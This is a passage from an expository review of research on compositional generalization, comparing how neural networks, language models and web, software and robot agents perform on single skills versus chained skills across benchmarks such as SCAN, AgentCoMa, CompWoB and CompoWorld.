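Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reported training a neural network to pass the "jump" test. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and changed only how they trained it. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains the network on many short episodes, each with its own invented language. In each episode, the network receives some words with their translations and then has to translate new combinations. For example, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous word three times", so the correct translation of "dax fep" is three red circles.

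Because the meanings change with every episode, the network can improve only by getting better at working out meanings from a few examples and combining them. After 100,000 episodes, Lake and Baroni tested the network on a language held back from training, and gave the same test to 25 people. The people gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. The scores are similar partly because the training data included typical human mistakes at about the human rate. When the best of the trained networks always gave its most probable answer, it got every question right.

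For SCAN, Lake and Baroni created the episodes by shuffling the meanings of the existing words. On the "jump" test, a transformer with ordinary training had an error rate of 99.27%, compared with 0.22% for one with the new training. This is good evidence that the earlier failure came from the training and not from an inability of neural networks to compose.

But the new training did not help on SCAN's length test. The error rate was 100% there and on three kinds of unfamiliar sentence structure in COGS, a benchmark in which models convert English sentences into logical forms. Shuffling the words gives a network practice with new words but not with longer answers or new structures. Lake and Baroni say the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the question is new. So someone who wants an agent to combine its skills in a certain way must still think of that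 way in advance and provide practice in it. The result is also weak evidence about ordinary language models, which nobody trains on episodes like these.

### Capitalizing words and swapping them

A language model can learn a small skill from examples in its prompt, without further training. In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) taught models two skills at a time this way. In one test, an asterisk before a word meant "capitalize", so "* apple" became "APPLE". Brackets around two words meant "swap", so "( farm frog )" became "frog farm". After ten such examples, the models had to turn "( * bell * ford )" into "FORD BELL".

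The main tests covered models that Meta and Mistral released in 2023. The results for Llama 2 70B, the largest of its family, are typical of the pattern:

| Skills | Each skill alone | Both, after examples of each alone | Both, after combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word, add 1 to a number | 99%, 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Capitalize words, swap them | 100%, 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Capitalize words, add two numbers written as words | 99%, 99% | 44% | 100% |

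The product rule predicts 100% for capitalizing and swapping together, so the composition gap is 63 points. Larger models were not reliably better. The 13-billion-parameter version of the original Llama scored 30% on this combination, and the 65-billion version scored 13%. GPT-4 and Claude 3, the leading models of early 2024, got an example of this combination wrong.

Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the skills act on different parts of the input. Given "684 cat", a model can add 1 to the number and capitalize the word independently. When both skills apply to the same words, one must act on the other's output. The easy case is f(x), g(y) and the hard case is f(g(x)). This resembles the difference between robot skills that change separate factors of the world and skills that change the same factor.

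The last column of the table shows that the model could perform the combined operation once it had seen it done. This suggests that it had trouble recognising which operation was needed. The prompt contains no rule for an asterisk and brackets appearing together, although most people would guess what to do.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on tasks that combine separate skills. Most of the models were from 2023, but they also included Llama 3.3 70B and two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts mixed examples of each separate skill with examples of the combination. More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the separate skills usually made the models worse at the combined task. The average accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama fell by 7.5% as the number of examples of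 each separate skill rose from 2 to 30.

The wrong answers show why. When the task was to replace two words with their opposites and swap them, a model that had seen many examples of opposites tended to replace the words but not swap them. It treated the question as another case of the most common kind of example in its prompt. Whether the examples shared symbols with the combined task mattered more than whether they shared content. If the combined task used a symbol that did not appear in the separate examples, adding more of those examples had almost no effect.

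Showing the intermediate step in the combined examples did not reliably help either, because the models could connect a separate example to the wrong step. Accuracy improved when Liu and colleagues rewrote each separate example as a combined example with one step marked as missing. The models therefore failed mostly because they did not choose the right sequence, whereas the kitchen robot had the right sequence and failed because of how it held the cup.

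### Everyday questions with two easy steps

Tests that use symbols such as asterisks and brackets are artificial. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains questions closer to what someone might ask an AI assistant. Each one requires a choice based on common sense and then a single sum. In one example, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all electrical items must go in a weatherproof cabinet. The number of items that go in is 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

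Every question comes with two simpler ones. The common-sense version asks which items go in the cabinet, without giving any quantities. The arithmetic version names the drill, cords and leaf blower and asks for the total. The test set has 180 questions, and the benchmark covers 61 models with 1.5 to 141 billion parameters, mostly open models from 2024 and 2025. All of them could write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows five of them, and 45 people who did the test without calculators:

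| | Common sense | Arithmetic | Both steps right separately | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.3% | 94.4% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 94.4% | 95.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

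For these five models, multiplying the first two columns gives the third to within one percentage point. For Llama 3.3 70B, 0.939 × 0.961 is 90.2%. The product rule works well for two questions asked separately, but it overestimates success on the combined question by 17 to 35 points. The people made more mistakes than the larger models on the separate steps, but their combined score is slightly higher than the rate at which they got both steps right, perhaps because different people answered the different versions of each question.

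Training models to reason did not remove the gap. SimpleRL 32B was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. Its gap was 27 points, compared with 17 for Llama 3.3 70B, which had no such specialised training.

Length explains little of the gap. When Alazraki and colleagues added the irrelevant quantities to the common-sense questions, most models did somewhat worse, but still much better than on the combined questions. Some two-step questions also produce almost no gap. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the average gap for 16 of the models was below 1 point. On Bamboogle, where both steps require factual knowledge, the models got both steps right 53% of the time and the combined question right 52% of the time.

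The researchers propose that questions mixing common sense with arithmetic are rare in training data, and that models treat them as plain arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons that mattered most for the combined questions overlapped 39% with those for arithmetic but only 3% with those for common sense. But the researchers examined neurons in just two small models, and the overlap does not prove that failing to use the common-sense neurons caused the mistakes.

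The separate questions also make it explicit that the model must make a choice ("Which items go into the cabinet?"), while in the combined question the model has to notice this itself. Some of the gap may therefore come from failing to see that there are two steps rather than failing to connect them. However, Alazraki and colleagues tried other ways of prompting the models to break the question into parts, and accuracy stayed similarly low.

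### Unstable knowledge or failed combination

A model can answer a question correctly once without having the skill being tested, because it may have guessed or may succeed only when the question is worded a certain way. A composition gap could therefore come entirely from unreliable individual skills rather than from a failure to combine them. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for separating these explanations, using questions about the dates of historical events. In one question, the model has to put four events in order: the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War.

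1. The model answers questions about each fact in several wordings. It must be right every time.
2. It answers each sub-question separately, in the form in which the fact appears in the full question. Again, it must get all of them right.
3. Only if it passes both checks does its answer to the full question count. The failure rate on these remaining questions is the "residual composition failure".

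The check for stable knowledge removed 15% to 44% of the cases that passed the sub-question check. But it lowered each model's overall failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, so unstable knowledge accounts for a small part of the failures.

The models were open models from 2023 to 2025 with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Three of them were about equally reliable on the facts alone, giving stable answers 88% to 90% of the time. On questions that combined two facts, Qwen3-8B never failed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% of the time and DeepHermes-3 failed 47% of the time. Each figure comes from 25 questions or fewer, but chance alone can't explain the difference between 0% and 47%. Qwen2.5's failure rate rose to 70% on questions with four facts and 81% on those with eight.

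The method's two checks establish that a model can recall the dates, but they do not test whether it can sort a list of dates it already has. This is a weakness because sorting is a separate skill and may be the unreliable one. The results depend heavily on which operation a question requires. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of the questions about which events came after a given one and 92.9% of those that asked for a ranking.

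The prompt also limited the models to between one and four sentences of reasoning. Yu and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-8B's "thinking mode" switched on, which allowed it to reason at length before answering. Its failure rate fell from 57% to 29% with four facts and from 92% to 23% with eight. It failed only 4% of the ranking questions, but still failed 53% of the questions about which events came later. The researchers examined 251 failures and found that 70 were scoring or format problems in which the reasoning was largely correct. So most of what the paper calls composition collapse occurs because the model has too little space to reason, though a smaller part remains when it can reason at length.

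Yu and colleagues also tried to remove the failures by training Qwen2.5 on questions with two and four facts. Different kinds of training on the same questions had very different effects on the failure rate for new four-fact questions:

| Training | Failure rate with four facts |
|---|---|
| None | 69.8% |
| Imitating correct final answers | 63.8% |
| Imitating written-out reasoning | 76.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.5% |

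The model's knowledge of the separate facts barely changed, so reinforcement learning must have improved how it used them. But on eight-fact questions, the failure rate fell only from 81% to 74%. It fell to 36% when a longer training run included such questions. This pattern resembles the results of SCAN's length test.

### Reinforcement learning on combined functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to compose functions in general. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so no model could have seen the names before or guessed what they meant. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas".

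The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, in two stages. First they taught it all 25 functions separately. They gave it each function's code, collected its correct answers and trained it on those answers with the code removed, so that it had to learn what each name meant. In the second stage, they compared several kinds of training on problems that gave only the functions' names, such as func_2(func_16(x)). They used one group of functions for this stage and tested the model on combinations of the others, so a model that had only memorised pairs of functions would fail.

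| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Next-token training on correct solutions with two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27–30% |

Next-token training taught the model to reproduce its own correct solutions one piece at a time. It used the same two-function problems as the successful reinforcement learning, so the problems alone do not explain the difference. Practice on single functions did not help either, even though it raised accuracy on them to about 90%. The model trained by reinforcement learning on two-function problems also solved about 15% of problems with four functions, though it had never had to combine more than two in training.

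This is progress in composing functions, but the product rule would still have predicted success rates that were far too high. If each function works 90% of the time, the rule predicts 81% for two functions, 73% for three and 66% for four.

The type of mistake also changed. On three-function problems, the less successful models ignored all but one function in more than half of their answers, much as models did with opposites and swaps. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this mistake disappeared. In the most common kind of failure (55%), the model got the problem's overall structure right but made an error in carrying out one of the functions.

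Some of these errors may be a textual version of the chained-start problem. In the first stage, the model practised each function on strings of 3 to 10 letters. But one function puts double angle brackets around every character, which turns 10 letters into 50 characters. The model then has to apply the next function to a string unlike any it practised that function on. Testing single functions on short strings would not reveal the problem.

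The ability to compose carried over to a different task. In Countdown, a player must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 − 14 + 18). A model that knew the basics of Countdown and the string functions solved 17% of problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and including pairs raised it to 35%, with no reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. A model that had learned to compose string functions but not the basics of Countdown failed completely. Yuan and colleagues conclude that composing is a separate skill, which a model can transfer to new material if it already has the component skills.

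### Where the ability to compose comes from

Yuan and colleagues compared models by allowing many attempts per problem. On problems with five functions, the advantage of the model trained on combinations over the original model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with roughly a thousand. This is evidence against the criticism that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, because the original model should then catch up given enough tries. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a transformer that learned to rewrite strings of symbols. It also reports that training on the model's own correct answers helped early on and then stalled.

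Other experiments suggest otherwise. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of problems in finite-field arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Reinforcement learning extended their ability to chains of three to five problems, but only if the earlier supervised training had included some chains of two. Without those, it did not help, even though the models could solve the separate problems. The paper describes this result as in tension with those of Yuan and colleagues. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen3 models and found that supervised training created the ability to compose, while reinforcement learning maintained it but did not extend it to greater depths. A handful of supervised examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, but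 ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect.

Both sets of results may be right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes earns a reward. Yuan and colleagues gave their model 16 attempts at each problem and discarded any problem on which every attempt failed, so the model must have been able to combine two functions occasionally before this training. It had presumably read a lot of code in which one function calls another. If a model never succeeds at a combination, a few supervised examples could produce the first successes that reinforcement learning needs.

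The two sides agree that practice on separate skills is not enough. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where reinforcement learning often raised accuracy on single skills above 69% but did little for problems that needed two of them. Practice on combinations has more general effects. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the other. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

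Reinforcement learning helps models with some combinations more than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented solutions to Countdown problems as trees in which each branch is a smaller calculation. After reinforcement learning, their models could produce tree shapes that were absent from the training data. The models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Among trees of the same depth, they remained unreliable on those with the heavier branch on the right, so depth alone did not predict success.

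Most of these experiments used open models from 2023 to 2025, so their percentages may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Letting Qwen3-8B reason in writing removed most of its failures with dates, and written reasoning also helped models in the running-total test. But the models in *AgentCoMa* could reason in writing too and still had large gaps, so reasoning does not solve the problem for every model and combination.

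### What a function on text leaves out

Even a perfect score on these tests would leave much of an action model untested. The skills have no real preconditions. In SCAN, "jump" always becomes JUMP, and no wall or closed door can prevent it. "Turn left" also has no effect on the commands that follow, because "walk" becomes WALK whichever way the imagined walker is facing. An agent moving through an actual building would need to keep track of obstacles and the direction it was facing.

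The persistence assumption also hardly applies here. The kitchen robot's plan relied on the cup staying full during the grasp, but when func_16 removes repeated letters, the next function takes only the resulting string as input, and there is no other object for func_16 to disturb. The questions in *AgentCoMa* describe garages and shopping, but the facts they state don't change while the model works.

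Mistakes are also easier to undo. A model that misapplies a function can start again from the original string, which is still in its prompt, whereas a robot that has spilled the water or a web agent that has submitted the wrong order cannot return to its starting point.

Failures on text functions are more informative than successes. A model that cannot combine two skills when the whole state is a short string it can read is unlikely to do better in a harder setting. Success shows that a model can put functions in the right order and pass on their results, but its skills might still interfere with each other in an environment where the effects of its actions persist. Web pages are the simplest such environment, and benchmarks such as CompWoB chain tasks on them.

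## Web and software agents on chained tasks

Actions on a web page can have lasting effects, as when logging in replaces the form with an inbox or closing a pop-up uncovers the button behind it. The best-known benchmarks that chain web tasks contain fewer of these effects than one might expect, and some of their largest composition gaps appear on pages where almost nothing changes.

### CompWoB

*Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CompWoB, the first benchmark to chain web tasks systematically. CompWoB was built from an older benchmark, MiniWoB, which has about 100 small simulated tasks, such as ticking checkboxes, entering a password or forwarding an email. By 2023 several agents matched the human success rate of 93.5% on MiniWoB.

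Furuta and colleagues graded 65 of these tasks as easy, medium or hard by averaging the success rates of earlier agents. They then drew tasks at random, mostly from the easy group, and kept the combinations that were feasible and realistic. This gave 50 combined tasks: 20 pairs, 10 triples, 5 chains of four to eight tasks, 5 that move from one page to another, and 10 pairs that include a task of medium difficulty. They joined the instructions with "and then", as in "Click on the link 'adipiscing', and then click on the 'submit' button". An attempt succeeds only if the agent completes every part in the right order.

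The researchers tested prompted and fine-tuned agents, and gave neither kind any examples of combined tasks. The prompted agents are large language models with worked examples of base tasks in their prompts. The three tested were RCI, which criticises and rewrites its own plan; AdaPlanner, which writes its plan as a Python program; and Synapse, which uses a prompt tailored to each base task. The fine-tuned agents are much smaller models, with at most 3 billion parameters, trained on hundreds of thousands of demonstrations of the base tasks.

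| Agent | Base tasks | Combined tasks | Combined tasks, steps named in another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted agents with GPT-3.5, average | 94.0% | 24.9% | 18.0% |
| RCI with GPT-4 | 94.0% | 56.0% | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuned agents, average | 85.4% | 54.8% | 31.0% |
| HTML-T5++, the best fine-tuned agent | 95.2% | 61.5% | 34.3% |

The prompted agents' fall from 94.0% on base tasks to 24.9% on combined tasks is the best-known result, but it makes them look worse at combining skills than they are. For a base task, the prompt contained worked examples of that same task. For a combined task, Synapse had examples of only one part, and RCI had examples of at most two, even when the task had eight parts. Some of the failures may therefore come from missing examples.

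HTML-T5++ gives a cleaner comparison, because it is a single trained model that uses no examples in its prompt. Furuta and colleagues made it by adding demonstrations of tasks that had too few and removing half of those for easy tasks. It then scored 100% on every easy base task in its evaluation, so the product rule predicts 100% for any combination of them:

| Combination of easy tasks | Number | Product rule | HTML-T5++ | HTML-T5++, steps named in another order |
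|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two on one page | 20 | 100% | 73.9% | 36.4% |
| Three to eight on one page | 15 | 100% | about 49% | about 12% |
| Two or more, with a change of page | 5 | 100% | 69.8% | 65.4% |

The agent succeeded 51.1% of the time on the ten pairs with a medium task, although it scored at least 94% on each medium task in its evaluation. Weak base skills cannot explain these gaps.

Across the 50 combined tasks, the product of the base success rates correlated at 0.69 with the average success rate of five agents. Tasks with harder parts tended to be harder, as the product rule implies, but the agents failed far more often than the rule predicts.

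### The same steps in another order

Furuta and colleagues also rewrote each instruction so that it named the steps out of order. "Click on the 'yes' button, and then select rJ and click Submit" became "Select rJ and click Submit, after clicking on the 'yes' button". The page and the correct actions stayed the same, so an action model that is correct for one version is correct for both. Yet the average success rate of the fine-tuned agents fell from 54.8% to 31.0%.

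This looks like a failure to choose the right sequence rather than a failure to execute it. One pair of tasks in the benchmark supports this reading. In both, the agent must log in and then find an item in a file tree. When both parts were on one page and the instruction listed the steps out of order, HTML-T5++ succeeded 8% of the time. With the same kind of instruction, it succeeded 99% of the time when the tree appeared only after login, so that the agent could not start with the tree.

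In most CompWoB tasks, nothing like this enforces the order. An agent can usually carry out the second part without the first, but the benchmark then marks the attempt as a failure. The order comes only from the instruction, whereas in the kitchen the robot cannot pour until it is holding the cup. CompWoB therefore tests whether agents carry out every part of a request, but it provides little evidence about whether they respect real preconditions.

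In the paper's examples, prompted agents using GPT-3.5 often skipped steps or typed into an element they should have clicked. Stronger models skipped fewer steps but made more small mistakes, such as looking for a button labelled "Submit" when the label was "submit".

### From three components to eight

CompWoB has only five tasks with four to eight parts, too few to show how success changes with length. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate longer tasks. The resulting benchmark, CompWoB+, builds them from ten base tasks, including clicking a link, reading a table and entering a time. For each length from three to eight parts, it has ten combinations with ten random versions of each, or 100 tasks.

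As the number of components rose from three to eight, the success rate fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

The product rule predicts some of this decline. If every component has the same success rate $p$, the forecast for eight is $p^8 = (p^3)^{8/3}$, or the rate for three raised to the power 8/3:

$$0.85^{8/3} \approx 0.65 \qquad\qquad 0.97^{8/3} \approx 0.92$$

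The rule predicts 65% for Qwen3-8B and 92% for GPT-4o-mini, so the composition gap is about 46 percentage points for both. The implied success rate per component falls from 95% on the short tasks to 81% on the long ones for Qwen3-8B, and from 99% to 91% for GPT-4o-mini. If errors were independent, these rates would be the same on short and long tasks.

The components probably differ in difficulty, but that could not explain a gap this large. Suppose one of the ten base tasks fails half the time and the others never fail. If components are drawn at random without repeats, that task appears in 30% of three-part combinations, which gives the observed 85% success rate. With eight parts, the success rate would be 60%, or 50% if every combination contained that task. Chance is not a good explanation either. With 100 tasks per size, Qwen3-8B's true success rate on three components could be as low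 as about 77%, but the forecast for eight would still be about 50%.

The failures also aren't caused by chained starts. In CompWoB+ the page is static, and the model writes out all its actions in a single answer. The submit buttons do nothing when clicked, so no component leaves the page in a bad state for the next. Instead, the amount of other material on the page and in the instruction changes. In an action model, the agent can click a button whenever the button is there, but the probability that it does so correctly seems to depend on how much else it has to do.

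A limit on reasoning may account for part of Qwen3-8B's decline. Li and colleagues allowed it 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning in each call, however many components the task had. But GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length before answering, had just as large a gap.

### Crowded pages

Li and colleagues argue that the page itself is the problem. A page with eight components contains a lot that is irrelevant to any one of them, which could make it harder both to choose the right action and to recognise a wrong one. Their method, Test-Time Environment Decomposition, has the model work on small pieces of the page first:

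1. The model splits the instruction into sub-goals and, for each one, copies out the part of the page that it needs.
2. It writes actions for each sub-goal using only that part.
3. A program carries out the actions in a copy of the small page and checks the result. If the model judges from this that the actions are wrong, it tries again, up to three times.
4. The model receives the full page and the full instruction, along with the successful small attempts as examples, and writes its final answer.

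With eight components, this raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B from 19% to 61% and that of GPT-4o-mini from 46% to 88%. Both final rates are within 4 points of the product rule's forecasts of 65% and 92%. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 78%.

The recovery confirms that the models could do the separate parts, but it doesn't show that crowding caused the failures. The method also splits the instruction, names the ten possible types of sub-goal, and gives the model several checked attempts at each part. The small pages keep the labels and structure of the original, so actions that worked on them should also work on the full page. By the last step, the model already has most of its answer and mainly needs to join the pieces.

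The results from the original CompWoB also suggest that crowding is not the whole explanation. Success tended to be lower when instructions were longer (a correlation of −0.58) and when pages were more deeply nested (−0.43). It correlated more weakly with the length of the page's code and with the number of elements on the page, which is the most obvious measure of crowding. The length of the instructions may therefore matter at least as much as crowding.

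Li and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly on WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of realistic websites, including an online shop and a site for hosting code. For these tests, they trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on its own assessments of its attempts:

| Version of the method | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|
| Splits the goal and trims the page | 21.0% |
| Splits the goal only | 15.0% |
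| Trims the page only | 12.4% |
| Does neither | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-8B with no extra training | 12.1% |

Trimming the page made no difference by itself, which suggests that clutter was not the only problem. Trimming the page and splitting the goal together helped much more than either change alone. With 561 tasks, each figure is uncertain by about 3 points, so the apparent benefit of splitting the goal could be chance, but the benefit of doing both is not. Trimming may work only when the model has a specific next step to guide what it keeps. For example, an agent looking for one person's commits on a code-hosting site can discard most of the page if its next step is "click the link to the commit history", but it has to keep far more if it has only the overall goal.

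### Stronger models and explicit reasoning

The models in these experiments are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, for which the gaps may differ in size. GPT-4o scored 23.5% on the WebArena tasks that Li and colleagues used. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in 2026, scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, which has tasks of similar difficulty but checks the answers differently. Models have therefore improved rapidly on long web tasks, but whether the composition gap has closed is unknown because nobody measured the parts of each task separately.

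Reasoning before acting may account for some of the progress. *Compositional Investigation* (Dhatri C and Yashwanth, 2026, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML) tested agents on faults in microservices, the small programs that together run a larger online service. The agent had to gather evidence, connect events across services, find the faulty code and edit it. A program that reproduces the original fault then checked whether the repair had worked, so the agent could not pass with a plausible explanation alone.

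Six frontier models each attempted five incidents. The three that reasoned before acting repaired all five, while the three that did not repaired one each. Two of the six shared a base model, grok-4-1-fast, which repaired five incidents with reasoning and one without. If reasoning made no difference, the chance that all four failures in those ten attempts would occur without reasoning is 1 in 42. The results across all six models make luck an even less likely explanation, although five incidents are a narrow sample of software faults.

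Dhatri C and Yashwanth conclude that reasoning works as a "compositional controller", which lets the agent commit to an intermediate conclusion and move on to the next stage. Most of the failed attempts never finished, which fits this explanation, since an agent that was only bad at editing code would more often submit a repair that didn't work. But reasoning could also have improved the separate skills, such as finding the faulty line. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving the non-reasoning model a correct diagnosis and seeing whether it could then write the repair.

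### Practice on recombined services

Experiments with functions on text found that models learn more about combining functions from practicing combinations than from practicing single functions. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with software in *CompoWorld*. They had coding agents build 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, with 10,130 tools in total. For tools that ordinary code could not reproduce reliably, a language model predicts what the tool would return and change.

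The services combine much as an action model assumes that skills do. The overall state is a list of each service's state, and using a tool in one service changes only that service's state. This design guarantees that the other services' states persist, so sending an email, for example, cannot alter the calendar. Information passes from one service to another only when the agent reads it in the first and uses it in the second.

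To create a task, the program takes a random walk of 7 to 12 visits among five services, so the agent has to return to at least one of them. Each step needs information that only the previous service can supply. In one kind of workflow, an agent looks up overdue tickets in a database, finds the required response in a manual, and then emails the managers and customers. Return visits are needed because something in between has made an earlier value out of date, so an agent that relies on the old value will get the task wrong. A coding agent turns the walk into a realistic request and solves it once to prove that it is possible. The agent in training sees the request and five extra, irrelevant services, but not the chain of dependencies.

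Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from April 2026, on 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning on 1,000 tasks. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows across several applications, its success rate rose from 10.33% to 32.33%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 28.17%, GPT-5.4 27.67% and Claude Opus 4.6 25.50%. Qwen's average gain across eight benchmarks was 9.17 points.

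The most useful comparison holds the number of training examples fixed. Each model in it learned from 1,000 successful attempts and had no reinforcement learning:

| Training | AutomationBench | τ³-Banking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.33% | 10.65% |
| 1,000 tasks that each use one service | 12.83% | 9.62% |
| 1,000 tasks that each combine services | 33.33% | 17.53% |

After practice with single services, the model barely improved on AutomationBench and did slightly worse on τ³-Banking, a test of customer support at a bank. Practice with combinations of services improved results on both. This supports the claim that coordinating services needs its own practice, but combined tasks are also longer and give the model experience with more tools. Yang and colleagues list greater complexity and diversity among the likely causes of the improvement. A fairer test would give both models the same number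 of tool calls in practice, not just the same number of tasks.

Nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. Reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points on average across the eight benchmarks. By contrast, reinforcement learning helped a lot in Yuan and colleagues' string-function experiment, where training on correct combined solutions had little effect. One possible reason is that their model imitated its own solutions, whereas this one imitated a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores 36.33% on AutomationBench. The trained model may have learned its teacher's methods without going beyond them.

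Even after training, the model completed most of a workflow much more often than all of it. Averaged over AutomationBench's six business areas, the trained model earned 73% of the partial credit but finished only 32% of tasks. GPT-5.4 earned 68% and finished 28%. An agent that updates a customer's record but doesn't send the notification gets credit for the update, although the customer would still consider the job a failure.

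### Skills with declared preconditions and effects

An alternative to training the agent is to describe its skills explicitly, as STRIPS did. Many language agents now draw on a skill library, a collection of reusable procedures for common jobs. The agent usually retrieves a few that look relevant as a flat list and has to work out how they fit together. *GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which two or three well-chosen skills helped most and comprehensive documentation made agents perform worse.

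In their system, GraSP, every skill in the library must come with a description of what it needs (its preconditions) and what it changes (its effects). A language model proposes skills for the task, and the system connects them in a graph. If one skill's effect satisfies another's precondition, an arrow runs from the first to the second. Other arrows show that one skill uses another's output, or that past experience favours running one before the other. For the task of putting a heated apple on a table, for example, the graph would place picking up the apple first, then heating it, then putting it down.

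The agent works through the graph in order, checking each skill's precondition before running it and its effect afterwards. If a check fails, the agent tries to repair only the part of the graph near the failure. It can insert a skill that supplies a missing precondition, correct the objects that a skill acts on, swap in another skill, change the arrows, or skip a skill whose result already holds. If the repair fails, it makes a new plan or falls back on ReAct, a standard method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting with no fixed plan. Shakey's execution monitor did a similar job in 1971.

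Xia and colleagues compared GraSP with an agent that had the same skills as a flat list. With DeepSeek V3.2, GraSP raised the average score from 74.9 to 80.6 on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and from 40.2 to 46.2 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The improvement on InterCode, from 79.1% to 79.6%, could be due to chance. InterCode tasks usually need only one computer command, so there is little structure for a graph to capture. Despite the added checks, GraSP cost about 40% less to run than the flat list on ALFWorld, because it did not send every skill's description to the model at each step.

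These gains could come from the symbols, meaning the declared preconditions and effects, or from the extra checking. The main comparison of components does not settle the matter, because no version in it keeps the graph but omits the checks:

| Version of GraSP | ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Complete | 80.6 |
| Without local repair | 78.6 |
| With a completely new plan after each failure | 77.4 |
| Without the graph | 76.8 |
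| Flat list of skills | 74.9 |

Two of these rows still show that an agent that makes a completely new plan after each failure does slightly worse than one that attempts no repair. The replanning agent knows that something went wrong, but it throws away the steps that worked. Checking therefore helps most when the agent can also tell which part of the plan is affected, and the symbols supply that information. After a failed precondition, local repair succeeded 84.2% of the time and a new plan 61.8%.

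In another test, making the skill descriptions worse lowered GraSP's score from 80.6 to 74.2, a larger loss than its advantage over the flat list with good descriptions. The quality of the symbols evidently matters, although bad descriptions would presumably hurt the agent with the flat list too.

GraSP also runs in a commercial system with more than 10,000 daily users. On 387 real cases, it reduced the failure rate from 26.1% to 13.1%. Xia and colleagues sorted the failures by cause:

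| Cause of failure | Flat list of skills | GraSP |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps in the wrong order | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Unchecked intermediate result | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Temporary fault in a tool | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| Wrong skill chosen | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| Impossible request | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Fewer ordering mistakes account for 6.9 points of the 13-point gain, and fewer unchecked results for 4.8. If the symbols reduced the ordering mistakes and the checking reduced the unchecked results, the symbols contributed somewhat more than half of the gain. This split is rough, because a precondition check would also stop a step that the agent attempted too early. The evidence indicates that both contribute, and that much of the checking depends on the symbols, which specify what to check.

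The declared preconditions and effects are not a sound action model. By GraSP's own checks, only 35% to 58% of attempts across the benchmarks succeeded with the first graph. Local repair solved another 12% to 25%, and 13% to 18% remained unsolved after every fallback. Some first plans failed for reasons that no description of the skills could fix. In a household game, for example, the agent may not know which cupboard holds the cup until it looks. But a planner that relied on the descriptions and carried out its first plan without checking would have failed on roughly half of the tasks.

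## Household robots that pass each skill and fail the chain

When a robot finishes a skill, its arm is in a new position, its camera points somewhere else and a drawer may still be open, so the next skill can start from a scene unlike any in its training. In July 2026, Rui, Zuo and colleagues at the company SimpleAI published *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, which compared how the same neural skills performed from clean starts and from chained starts.

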